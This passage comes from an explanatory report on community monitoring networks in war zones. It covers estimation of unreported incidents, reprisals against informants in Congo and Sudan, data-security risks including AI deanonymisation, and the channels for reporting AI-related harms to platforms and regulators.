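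The payments were cheap for a lender. An honest participant could expect to earn about $1.70 more, two-thirds of an average day's wage, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the experiment's main findings and found one coding error that did not change the conclusions. Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026), in *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information*, are testing two similar tools among business owners in Ghana but have not yet reported experimental results.

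The payments may not work as well in a war. Business owners in Amravati knew their neighbours' shops firsthand, whereas monitors may all have heard the same rumour. Because the truth serum bases payments on a comparison of people's answers, it can reward a shared mistake. A reporter who hopes to bring soldiers to protect her village also won't change her story for $1.70. For visible harms, it would be safer to pay a bonus when a later visit confirms details such as the place and the number of families. Roth and Rigol found that payments after verification improved accuracy about as much as payments that compared people's answers.

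Averaging several people's answers is cheaper still. In Amravati, when no grant was at stake, the average of a group's rankings was about one and a half times as informative as one person's. Averaging removes individual mistakes and some personal favours, but not a belief that everyone shares.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Even a careful network leaves out some incidents. If a second organisation has compiled its own list for the same district and period, an analyst can use the overlap to estimate how many incidents neither of them recorded. With *n*₁ incidents on one list, *n*₂ on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

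*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a community network lists 40 false evacuation orders, a group of local radio stations lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The network recorded 12 of the stations' 30, or 40%. If it also recorded 40% of all the false orders, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 58 different orders (40 + 30 − 12), so 42 would be on neither.

This holds only if the lists are independent, every incident has a similar chance of appearing on each list, and staff correctly recognise when two entries describe the same incident. Even then, the margin of error from chance is wide, roughly 65 to 130 in this example.

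| Situation | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| Shared sources add six matches | 40 | 30 | 18 | 67 |
| Staff fail to recognise four matches | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 |
| Rare AI-driven harms | 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| The same, with one more match | 6 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| The same, with no match | 6 | 5 | 0 | None possible |

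Shared sources make the estimate of total incidents too low. If monitors phone the radio stations, or both lists copy from the same messaging group, the same incidents will appear on both lists, and the analyst will mistake the large overlap for thorough coverage. An incident database compiled from news has the same problem if the monitoring network also tips off journalists.

Phone coverage can cause the same error even when the two organisations never communicate. Suppose 50 orders occur where there is a signal and each list independently catches 60% of them, while another 50 occur in remote places and each list catches 10%. Each list will then contain about 35 orders, with 18 or 19 in common, and the formula will give about 66 instead of 100. Separate estimates for connected and remote places would solve this in principle, but the remote lists would have about five orders each and usually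 one or none in common, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

Mistakes in matching can push the estimate in either direction. Missed matches make it too high, and they are likely when reports are vague about place. In an article for Good Authority, Weidmann compared 1,077 lethal events in Afghanistan that appeared in both the news and military records. The two sources' locations were within 15 km of each other for only about half of the events, and their death tolls also agreed for about half. When reporters divide the work, as they did in Voix des Kivus, their reports overlap less, which also raises the estimate.

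For AI-driven harms, the main difficulty is small numbers. If a district has 20 such harms in a year and each list independently records a fifth of them, there is a 44% chance that the lists will not overlap at all. One match more or fewer can halve or double the estimate. The formula also can't count harms that no list could have included, such as a cloned voice that everyone believed or a detention that nobody suspected was linked to face recognition.

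An analyst would do better to apply the formula to a more common, visible event, such as false evacuation orders of any origin, and then have specialists examine a random sample of the recordings. If the specialists found AI in five of 20 recordings and could not tell for another five, AI's share of the sample would be between 25% and 50%. Applied to the estimated 100 orders, that share suggests that between 25 and 50 were made with AI. This range does not account for the margin of error in the estimate of 100 or for the small sample. It also assumes that AI was equally common among the 42 orders that nobody recorded, which the specialists could not examine.

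## Security risks to the people who report

Staff need details of place, time and wording to tell whether two lists describe the same event, but those details can also lead an armed group to the person who reported it. If hundreds of people heard the commander's false order but only one woman remarked on its odd greeting, a report that mentions the greeting points to her even if it leaves out her name.

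The danger may come from a commander's men, a rival militia, a government security service or a neighbour with a grudge. They may harm the monitor, her family, the people she names, or someone they wrongly suspect of reporting.

| Stage | How someone could find out | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Neighbours see staff visit, or hear who went to a training | The monitor, and anyone who turned the role down |
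| Phone | A guard reads the messages, or notices a phone the owner couldn't afford | The monitor and her contacts |
| Transmission | Phone company records show repeated calls to one number | Everyone who calls that number |
| Storage | Someone hacks, seizes or copies the files | All the monitors at once, and the people they named |
| Sharing | A recipient passes the report to the force that committed the abuse | The people named, or a whole village |
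| Publication | A detail that few people knew points to the source | The monitor, or a neighbour blamed in her place |

Encryption mainly protects transmission. It doesn't help when a guard makes the owner unlock her phone.

The danger can also grow long after the report. When a new authority takes over a town, it can use a register of monitors that was safe under the previous one to find targets. In early 2025 the Rwanda-backed rebel group M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities of eastern Congo's Kivu provinces. News Central's *UN Urges Urgent Action to Protect Activists in Eastern DR Congo* describes credible reports that M23 was compiling lists of activists to detain. After mass prison breakouts, convicted militia leaders also threatened people who had helped bring them to justice.

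### Reprisals in eastern Congo

The UN peacekeeping mission in Congo, MONUSCO, created community alert networks after it failed to prevent mass rapes around the town of Luvungi in 2010. Residents called focal points warn the mission of threats by phone or radio, and most keep the role secret from their neighbours. In the early years, however, the mission gave some focal points new phones or radios, which made them identifiable. Attackers targeted some of them. Henigson (2020), in *Community Engagement in UN Peacekeeping Operations*, reports that reprisals became less frequent after the networks switched to more discreet methods, such as toll-free numbers, which work from an ordinary phone.

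The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one interview with UN staff, and Henigson gives no counts. Reprisals might also have fallen because armed groups moved away, or because frightened focal points stopped calling.

More recent cases involve people who worked openly or semi-openly with the mission's human rights office and other sections. A 2025 United Nations report describes seven reprisals in North Kivu and Ituri, against five women and two men. It attributes four to M23, two to local armed groups and one to the state. It doesn't identify any of the seven as a member of an alert network, so the cases show what can happen to known informants but don't establish how often secret informants face reprisals.

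In one case, about 40 armed men abducted a woman who was a focal point for the human rights office. They beat her and accused her of giving information to the UN and leasing it land for a base. Some of the men helped her escape after two days. In another case, the head of a local organisation changed his phone number several times, but M23 kept finding the new one. In a third, M23 spent weeks threatening a young woman who shared security information, then searched for her after a public outcry over killings in her area. The timing suggests that the publicity increased the danger to her, whether or not she was the source.

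Families are also at risk. The United Nations' *RDC* (2026), a statement by independent experts, includes an allegation that armed men abducted and assaulted a human rights defender's wife to make her reveal where he was hiding.

The UN thinks its seven cases understate the true number. Many victims fled before they could report, and others refused to let the UN record their cases because they feared further reprisals. Monitors stay silent for the same reason, so some of the evidence about how dangerous monitoring is goes unrecorded.

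In central and northern Mali, even entering a UN base could put someone at risk. Henigson reports that people who had dealt with the mission there were kidnapped, tortured or killed, mostly by violent extremist groups. The mission paid national organisations to do some of the work, since residents could meet them more safely, but it could not check how well this worked. Many organisations then kept their distance from the UN to protect themselves.

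### Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

The volunteers of Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, better known for running kitchens, also document abuses by both the army and the RSF. Arab News' *In Sudan’s war, grassroots network steps in where authorities fail* says both sides view them with suspicion. One volunteer said arrest was the biggest risk, because the authorities associate the rooms with the earlier revolution.

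Sudan Tribune's *43 emergency room volunteers killed in Khartoum* (2025) reported in August 2025 that the Khartoum emergency room had counted 43 dead volunteers, but the spokesman it quotes said the count covered only the first year of the war, to April 2024. The room had no figures for volunteers in detention. Another group reported that ten volunteers were among 50 civilians killed in one week in March 2025, according to Sudan Tribune's *50 civilians killed, dozens detained in Khartoum in one week, groups Say* (2025).

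These counts combine volunteers who may have been killed for passing on information with those who died in shelling or robberies, or because of their politics, so they don't measure reprisals for reporting. The deadly Facebook accusation against a Khartoum kitchen, for example, was about feeding soldiers. Still, a volunteer who reports abuses risks reprisal in addition to these other dangers.

Arrests show more clearly what a phone can reveal. In June 2026, a force linked to Sudan's intelligence service detained three members of a response room in El Obeid for about two days. EU SEE's *Arbitrary arrest, and alleged sexual violence against members of Al-Wehda Emergency Room* (2026), an alert from an EU-funded project that monitors conditions for civil society, says officers searched the volunteers' phones and accused them of cooperating with the RSF. According to the survivors' testimony,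 two men from the service raped one volunteer. After their release, the volunteers had to report to the service every week.

That same month a court in eastern Sudan sentenced another volunteer, Alaa El-Din Al-Sharif, to five years in prison for "waging war against the state". EU SEE's *Sentencing of activist Alaa El-Deen Al-Sharif to five years in prison* (2026) notes that the judge did not read out any reasons. ISHR, a human rights organisation based in Geneva, describes at least 25 women held in army-controlled areas for "collaboration", most of them accused because of messages, photos or social media posts. The New Arab's *Thousands in Sudan are facing life and death sentences* reports that the RSF also punishes people it suspects of helping its enemy, using enforced disappearance and summary execution. A photo of a damaged building could therefore endanger the person carrying it at either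 side's checkpoints.

The volunteers have had little help with digital security. In allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025), an Ayin Network report, a member from Bahri, north of the capital, said his room had no organised digital security or training. At most, volunteers encrypted their calls and used software that hides which sites they visit. Neither measure would have protected the three in El Obeid once officers had their phones.

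### When an organisation loses the data

A breach of a central file can expose thousands of people, many more than the monitor and contacts exposed when one phone is seized. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross disclosed that hackers had entered servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people, detainees and families separated by war. It said at the time that it had no sign that anyone had published or sold the data. The clearest harm was the interruption to its work reuniting families, because it temporarily shut down the systems it used to do this.

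Data can also reach a dangerous recipient when organizations or governments share it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had shared data on Rohingya refugees with Bangladesh, which submitted the details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar, the country they had fled, to check who could return. The agency said it had asked for consent. Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said staff had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. Some hid in other camps after learning that Myanmar had cleared them to return.

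In a third case, in February 2022, a British defence official mistakenly emailed a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many because they had worked with British forces. The public learned of it only in July 2025. A government-commissioned review concluded that appearing in the spreadsheet was unlikely on its own to make the Taliban target someone, partly because they already had other records. That conclusion is reasonable but would be hard to test, because the Taliban rarely explain how they found a former interpreter they have killed.

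Officials deliberately shared the Rohingya data, so better passwords would not have prevented the exposure. A network can limit such damage only by holding less information and deciding in advance who may never receive it.

### The precautions of Voix des Kivus

Voix des Kivus took unusual care over security. It expanded beyond its first four villages only after a year of monitoring, and Van der Windt and Humphreys required at least 40% of a village to attend a meeting, hear about the project and consent before it could start there.

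The public version of the project's weekly bulletin left out the names of the villages, which appeared only in a sensitive version sent to a few approved organisations. Leaving out the names mattered because the reporters in every village included the chief and the head of the women's association, or their appointees, so anyone who knew which villages took part could have guessed who was reporting.

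From August 2010, reporters could add a number to each message to show who could see it. A 4 restricted it to the project's staff, a 3 added close partners, a 2 added the UN mission, and a 1 allowed the project to share it with everyone. Of the 1,468 messages with a code, 1,092 were for everyone and 176 were for staff only. More than half of all event messages had no code, and reporters said they preferred to leave the decision to the project. A network that copies this system should treat a missing code as a 4 until someone has asked the reporter.

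In 18 months, no reporter raised a security concern. This is encouraging, but the pilot was too small to establish that the method is safe. If serious reprisals happen independently at a rate of *r* per reporter per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years of combined reporting is

P(none) = e^(−*rT*)

The first four villages had 12 reporters, so the year of monitoring covered about 12 reporter-years. If one reporter in 20 suffered a serious reprisal each year, there would still have been a 55% chance of seeing none. Most of the other villages joined only in the last few months, so the whole 18 months covered about 30 reporter-years. At a rate of one in 50 a year, the chance of seeing no reprisals would again have been 55%, but a network of 1,000 reporters would have about 20 victims a year.

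These figures understate the uncertainty because the risks to the 54 reporters were not independent. An armed group that discovered one reporter might well have found the other two in the village. The risk could also be different in a larger project, which Van der Windt and Humphreys warn might attract the interest of armed groups. They say they did not assess this danger because they could not bear the risks themselves.

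### How AI changes the danger

Removing a name from a report protects its author less than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to match anonymised accounts on an English-language technology forum with professional profiles. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none.

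Those users had written far more about themselves than a monitor does in a text message, and mostly in English, so the method may work much less well on a thirty-word message in Kanuri. But an armed group searching a village has only a few hundred people to consider, and it may already know who was near the road that morning.

Software used to identify reporters can also endanger people who never reported anything. Suppose a village has 500 adults, three of whom are reporters, and the software correctly flags two of them but also flags 1% of the other adults. A militia using it would get about seven names, about five of them wrong, and might punish everyone on the list.

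AI also makes it quicker to search a seized phone. In early 2025 Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools police use to extract data from phones, introduced AI features that summarise chats and audio. There is no evidence that the officers in El Obeid used AI. But a guard who reads the messages himself may give up after a few minutes, while software can go through years of them, including voice notes that once took a long time to play. Monitors can no longer count on the limited protection they had when nobody had time to read everything.

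A third risk comes from the network's own staff. A coordinator with 40 voice notes to translate might paste them into a commercial chatbot. The provider then holds a copy that its employees, a hacker or a court may be able to obtain. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted, and the general order lasted several months. In October that year, the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia disclosed that a former contractor had uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with personal details of up to 3,000 people from a flood recovery programme. The authority had no evidence at that point that anyone had made the data public. The same mistake with a list of monitors could be far more serious.

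Staff can avoid much of this by using translation software that runs on their own computers, although it may translate low-resource languages less accurately. If they must use an outside service, they should first remove names, places and unusual details. Voice notes need particular care because the voice can identify the speaker.

AI can also help discredit someone an opponent has already identified. The UN's 2025 report describes an apparently AI-generated video that imitated Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist living abroad who had cooperated with the UN, and attributed false statements to her. A similar video showing a monitor praising one side in a war could lead the other side to target her.

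### Reports as military intelligence

A report that helps protect civilians can also help an army. Nonviolent Peaceforce's *Can civilians fill the peacekeeping gap in eastern DRC* says that women traders in Kalehe, Uvira and Walungu in South Kivu share information about safe routes to market. A message warning traders to avoid a road because fighters have put up a barrier there would also tell the fighters' enemies where to find them.

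The language a network uses can increase suspicion. Smith calls local people "the most vital source of intelligence" for preventing atrocities. She means it as praise, but a militia that found the phrase in a monitor's training papers might conclude that the monitor was gathering intelligence.

The risk depends even more on who receives the report. MONUSCO lists the alert networks among the tools of its civil affairs section, which is civilian, but in 2013 the UN Security Council also gave the mission a brigade to "neutralize" rebel groups. A rebel commander has little reason to believe that calls to the civilian section never reach the brigade. Gorur (2013), in *Community Self-Protection Strategies*, also warns that when peacekeepers tell allied government forces where people are fleeing, attackers inside or outside those forces may learn the route. In several Congolese communities, residents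 told researchers that armed groups had attacked civilians for appearing to shift their loyalty.

Some reports can also put the reporter's legal protection from attack at risk. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, passing on tactical targeting information for a specific attack can count as direct participation. Telling an air force where a rocket launcher is currently parked might therefore count, but reporting that families have fled does not.

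For this reason, the strike entry on the illustrative code sheet has fields for what the building was used for and who was inside, but not for where the nearest fighters are. Even so, the exact time and place of an explosion can help the attacker correct its aim. The network should keep those details for investigators and release them only after they have lost their military value. It should also publish a rule that it never gives live positions to any armed force. Armed groups may not believe the rule, but monitors can cite it if accused of passing on positions.

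### What protection costs

Most protections make reports slower, harder to check or available from fewer places.

| Protection | Effect on speed | Effect on verification | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phones and a toll-free number | Very fast | Staff get no file to examine | Limited to places with a signal |
| Reports made only in person | Hours or days slower | Staff can ask questions | Few villages |
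| Names stored apart from reports | Slightly slower | Fewer staff can call the source back | Little change |
| Early deletion of messages and files | Little change | Specialists may have no original | Little change |
| Village names and unusual details removed | Up to a day slower | Recipients can't check for themselves | More organisations can receive the report |
| Delayed publication | Days or weeks slower | Staff have more time to check | The public gets no early warning |

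Security precautions cause the most difficulty with synthetic media. A forensic specialist needs the original file, but keeping it on the monitor's phone could get her arrested. When a recording has spread widely, staff can often get a copy from somebody outside the area and let the monitor delete hers. If only a few people received it, the file may reveal the source, and it may be better to do without the analysis.

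Removing details also makes it harder to estimate how many incidents went unreported. If the network changes "Tuesday at the mill" to "this week in the district", an analyst can no longer match the report with an entry on a radio station's list. One trusted person could compare the two original lists and release only the number of matches. This protects the monitors better than exchanging the lists, but it makes that person a valuable target.

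Speed should usually come first in responding to the false order attributed to the commander. But the radio station can broadcast his denial without mentioning that anyone reported the message, and the coordinator can keep the odd greeting in the notes and out of the broadcast.

### When not to collect a report

Some information is too dangerous to collect, however accurate it would be. Staff should ask a monitor for a report only if a mediator, aid agency, investigator or local leader could act on it or might need it later. Otherwise the monitor would take a risk for nothing. Staff also should not ask if a safer source has the same information, such as a public post, a satellite image or a relative who has left the area.

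A network should never ask a monitor to go closer to something they have noticed, because a resident who photographs a checkpoint, counts fighters in a camp or asks what is on their laptops looks like a spy. The network should also refuse information about current military positions, even when a monitor offers it.

Consent also limits what staff can collect. Gorur's research team in Congo interviewed only adults who had agreed individually, spoke to them in private and recorded their answers in a form that would not endanger anyone if intercepted. A chief's permission is not enough, and people who think their food depends on answering are not free to refuse. The people named in a report usually haven't consented, so staff shouldn't write down their names unless the response requires them.

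Collecting reports of sexual violence needs stricter rules. In its 2007 recommendations for emergencies, the World Health Organization says that basic care for survivors must be available locally before anyone begins work that may lead them to disclose what happened. The same rule would make sense for the fake humiliating images on the code sheet, because without a caseworker to help the victim, a report mostly creates another record of the abuse.

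Staff should stop routine collection when they can no longer protect the information they already hold. If an armed group takes the district, searches phones and looks for informants, staff should tell monitors to stop, delete what they safely can, and move or destroy the register of names. Willing monitors may object, and the network will lose routine reports from the area when the violence may be worst. A monitor who learns of an attack can still warn her neighbours in person, which leaves no record on her phone.

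## What happens after a report is sent

A monitor who takes these risks needs someone who will act on the report. In Nasarawa, a state in central Nigeria, residents recognised signs of a coming attack and asked the local police for protection. The police ignored them, and nobody hindered the attack. Smith, who retells the case from a 2017 report, gives no account from the police, who may have had too few officers or heard many such warnings before. More information would probably not have helped, because the residents had already noticed the right signs and told the police.

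*Trusted Community-Security Collaboration Leads to Arrest of Suspected Kidnappers in Nasarawa State* (Search for Common Ground, 2026) describes a more recent case from the same state that went better. At a training session, community representatives told security agencies about suspected kidnapping gangs around the city of Lafia, and within 24 hours the agencies had arrested five suspects. This is the organiser's own account, and it gives no information on whether the five were guilty. The agencies also had little time to check the accusations before making the arrests. The article's most hopeful quote, "our voices matter", is from an officer of the state security service rather than a community representative.

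### How often warnings lead to action

In a 2014 evaluation of peacekeeping missions that had orders to protect civilians, the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services examined 507 attacks on civilians described in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013. The missions reported an immediate response to 101 of them, or 20%.

This figure covers attacks rather than warnings, so it is only a rough guide to how often an alert leads to action. Some missions may have heard of an attack too late or responded without reporting it. The figure also omits successful prevention, because when a patrol scares off attackers, there is no attack to record.

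Even so, it suggests where a network's effort might go. The chance that a network averts a harm is roughly

P(averted) = P(reported) × P(delivered in time) × P(acted on) × P(action works)

where each step assumes that the previous one succeeded. Suppose monitors report 70% of harms, 80% of those reports arrive in time, recipients act on 20% of them and half of the actions work. The network then averts 5.6% of harms. Better training that raised reporting to 90% would increase this to 7.2%. Persuading recipients to act on 40% of reports would increase it to 11.2%.

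A network can measure the third term by logging who received each warning, when they replied and what they did. Most organisers will dislike publishing the result, but funders need it to decide whether to pay for more monitors or for someone to visit the police every week.

### Who can act, and what they need to know

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know | Proof of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
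| Residents and local radio | Correct a rumour, stay or leave | Whether the claim is true, and when someone last checked | Not needed |
| Aid agencies | Reopen a refused case, move a food distribution | Who was turned away, where and when | Needed only to repair the software |
| Platforms | Remove or label a post, close an account | The link, a translation and why the post is dangerous there | Seldom needed to remove a post |
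| AI developers | Close an account, change a model | The product, and the prompt and output or the original file | Needed |
| Militaries | Take a building off a target list, investigate a strike | The exact place, its current use and who is inside | Not needed |
| Regulators | Demand records, order changes, impose fines | The provider, the system, the harm and the rule broken | Needed |

The radio station can broadcast the commander's denial after one phone call. If an aid agency's software rejects a family, staff can approve food for them the same day and examine the software afterwards. But if a chatbot has recommended a mined road, its developer has to reproduce the failure before changing the model. The exact question and answer in the original language may make that possible, but a neighbour's summary usually won't.

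Platforms' rules on incitement apply whether a person or an AI system made the post, but labelling a post as manipulated media requires some evidence of manipulation. That evidence need not be conclusive. Meta's human rights report for 2025 (Meta, 2026) describes an audio clip in which two Iraqi Kurdish politicians seemed to discuss rigging an election. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, considered the clip likely to be manipulated and ruled that Meta should have labelled it "High Risk".

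For militaries the obstacle is often the route. At Minab, as described above, an analyst's note about the school never reached the target file.

### Early warnings to Facebook

The best-documented local warnings to a technology company concern Facebook, now part of Meta, and predate the spread of generative AI. In September 2017, chain messages on Messenger told Buddhists in Myanmar that Muslims would attack on 11 September, while a matching version told Muslims that Buddhists would attack. Local organisations found the messages and emailed the company. When Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the company's systems had detected them, six Myanmar groups replied in an open letter that they had raised the alarm themselves, and that the messages had already been spreading for three days when they did. Zuckerberg apologised for not making their role clear.

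The messages closely resemble the commander's false order, since both frighten people into acting before they can check. The company responded, but the local groups had no emergency channel and depended on knowing whom to email. That year, more than 700,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital rights association APC, argues that underinvestment in local-language moderation let much of the propaganda against the Rohingya stay online. It describes a similar failure in Sri Lanka in 2018, where a consultancy hired by Meta found that the company had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala. Civil society groups there said Facebook had not addressed most of their reports.

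In Ethiopia, Facebook posts in October 2021 named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and made accusations against him. His son Abrham says he reported the posts. Gunmen killed the professor outside his home on 3 November. Abrham says the company told him eight days after the killing that it had removed one of the posts. He and others sued Meta in Kenya, where the High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. The court has not yet established whether the posts led to the killing.

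### Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives selected organisations a separate way to report dangerous content on Facebook and Instagram. In February 2023 it had 465 members in 122 countries, all unpaid. Internews, a media-support nonprofit that belongs to the programme, gathered the experiences of 24 members for its review *Safety at Stake* (2023).

Replies took between one day and eight months. Partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 24 to 72 hours after the full-scale Russian invasion, while partners in Ethiopia often waited weeks or months for replies to similar reports. Every partner who had used the channel had reported something they believed would cause imminent harm. One partner had reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts broke no rules, and removed them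 only after the partner sent news of the man's murder.

Partners with a personal contact at Meta did much better, and some skipped the official channel and messaged that person directly. This works only until the contact leaves, and a small group in a new conflict is unlikely to have such a contact.

Internews recruited participants from organisations it knew, and Meta objected that the sample was too small to give an accurate picture. However, Meta had declined to tell its other partners about the review or to share its average response times. Meta later published some figures, after the Oversight Board criticised its handling of a video from Haiti that called for a lynching. A partner had reported the video 11 days after it appeared, and Meta took another eight days to remove it.

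Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) reports that the company resolved 81% of cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier. The median time was 0.87 days, even though partners were reporting about four times as much content. These figures are compatible with Internews' findings. One partner had told Internews that about 20% of its reports took weeks or got no response, and a median under one day doesn't show how long the slowest fifth of cases took. The figures are also worldwide, so they don't show whether Ethiopian partners still wait longer than Ukrainian ones. Meta counts a case as resolved when it sends a final answer, even if that answer is a refusal.

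Even the median of about 21 hours is too slow for families who have to decide the same night. The channel covers only Facebook and Instagram, so it would be little use against a voice message spreading through private WhatsApp groups.

In 2025 the programme led Meta to remove more than 60,000 pieces of content. That would be about three in ten of the items partners reported, if they reported content all year at the mid-2024 rate. The true share could be quite different, because some partners ask Meta to restore accounts rather than remove posts. Meta also says that partners' warnings about eastern Congo led it to declare a crisis there under its internal rules, after which it reviewed its keywords for finding harmful posts. This is a good example of local knowledge changing a company's behaviour, though Meta does not report whether violence fell or how quickly it answered partners that year.

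Local reports have probably become more important to Meta's moderation since January 2025, when the company limited its automatic detection mainly to illegal and severe content and began to wait for user reports before acting on lesser violations. But Meta may now have fewer people to read those reports. According to APC, Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some in teams that handle harmful content, and news outlets reported in June that it planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. APC does not say whether the cuts included staff who answer Trusted Partners. In 2023, Meta told Internews that it did not use automation to assess Trusted Partners' reports.

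### Formal channels in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights, to the authority of the member state where the incident happened. High-risk uses include some face recognition and decisions about public benefits. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for the rest (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), also expects full effect in 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the amendments, which the European Parliament adopted in June, as mostly a way of buying time. The duty to report incidents will probably have little practical effect before the new dates.

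Even then it will seldom help a village in a fragile setting. An incident in Nigeria happens outside the member states, and the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. A community group can't file a serious-incident report itself, because that duty falls on the provider. It can complain to a national authority if it has grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't guarantee the group a substantive reply.

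Sending the report to the developer is more promising. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a network sends a developer good evidence that such a model contributed to a death, the developer may have to report it to the Office.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also create a way for members of the public to report incidents, and this is not limited to Californians. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from "catastrophic" risks, which involve more than 50 deaths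 or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A child's death after a false evacuation order would almost certainly not qualify. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a template with 29 criteria for describing an incident. A network could use these criteria to make its records comparable with other people's, but the framework doesn't provide anyone to contact about an incident.

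| Channel | Can a community group in a fragile state use it? | Must anyone reply to the group? |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious-incident reporting | No, providers report | No |
| EU complaints | Yes, if it suspects a breach of the Act | No guaranteed answer on the substance |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but few cases qualify | No |
| OECD framework | Only as a template | No |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, generally with a link to a published account | No |
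| Meta's Trusted Partner channel | Only if Meta has admitted it | No legal duty; in 2023 Meta expected to take one to five days |

The AI Incident Database is the most open of these, but a confidential phone call from a monitor does not fit its usual form, and publishing an account of the call could expose her. An entry may help researchers years later, but it won't oblige a company to do anything.

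*Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a 2024 study that compared official initiatives in five jurisdictions. Only China's addressed reporting by citizens. The study recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary and citizen reports, and having an independent agency investigate serious cases. Such an agency could help a village if it accepted cases from abroad, because it could demand the company records that residents lack.

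### Designing a better channel

A network that wants its own route for sending reports to companies and authorities must make design choices that older industries have already made. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven such choices from a study of nine American industries, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power. None of these industries resembles a war zone, so their lessons apply only by analogy.

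| Choice | Options | A reasonable choice for a community network |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning and protection, with separate referral to lawyers |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, companies, governments and others | Monitors report to a trusted local organisation |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, through one form |
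| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Near misses and harms, plus a few agreed hazards |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for monitors, mandatory for companies |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with someone who has agreed to reply |

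Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely support both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering information that may get them punished. The American aviation regulator solved this by having NASA, which has no power over airlines, collect safety reports. The regulator generally can't use these reports to punish anyone, and NASA has received more than two million since 1975. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, so a good design doesn't guarantee that many companies will join.

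For a village, a national human rights organisation or a university might play NASA's role. Anonymous reporting would protect monitors more than confidential reporting, but staff could not call them back to ask what was wrong with the commander's greeting. Including near misses would preserve cases that a count of injuries would omit, such as a false order that was corrected over the radio before anyone left.

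Residents should not have to work out which authority or company is responsible. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a public authority 10%. Similarly, a family refused food will probably complain at the aid office rather than to a software company abroad. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point that forwards reports of spills, rail accidents and other emergencies to the right agency. A network's coordinator can do the same if she has agreed in advance with each company and agency who will respond and how quickly.

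### What silence does to later reporting

Two of the 24 partners in the Internews review had stopped reporting because Meta didn't answer or took too long. Others said they had become less willing to report. "Our motivation is entirely dependent on the response we get from Facebook," one said. Some American railway companies also left their reporting scheme because they thought it was ineffective. Search for Common Ground says many residents of Nasarawa had regarded reporting as "risky or pointless" and withheld information from the security agencies.

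The evidence is mostly people's own accounts of their motives. Messages to Voix des Kivus also fell to zero after feedback stopped, but the project stopped providing phone credit at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. Smith argues that people report more often when they see results, and that communities whose warnings go unheeded find other ways to defend themselves, which could mean forming a militia in a place with many guns.

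Small monthly losses quickly shrink a network of monitors. Suppose a network starts with 100 monitors, and a tenth of those remaining give up each month because nobody answers them. After a year, about 28 are left. If answering half of them cut the monthly loss to 5%, about 54 would remain.

A useful reply can contain bad news. The coordinator might tell a monitor that the police received her warning on Tuesday and have not responded, so that she can warn her neighbours not to count on them. Staff should reply through a channel that is safe for her and should not promise soldiers or food in return for reports.

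### Cost and continuity

Phone credit can be less than a third of the cost. In a hypothetical budget, giving 100 monitors $5 each a week in credit costs $26,000 a year. Five local staff at $10,000 each cost $50,000, and visits to ten villages a month at $100 a visit cost $12,000, for a total of $88,000. A manager who had to save money could dismiss the staff and keep every monitor, but then nobody would check or answer the reports.

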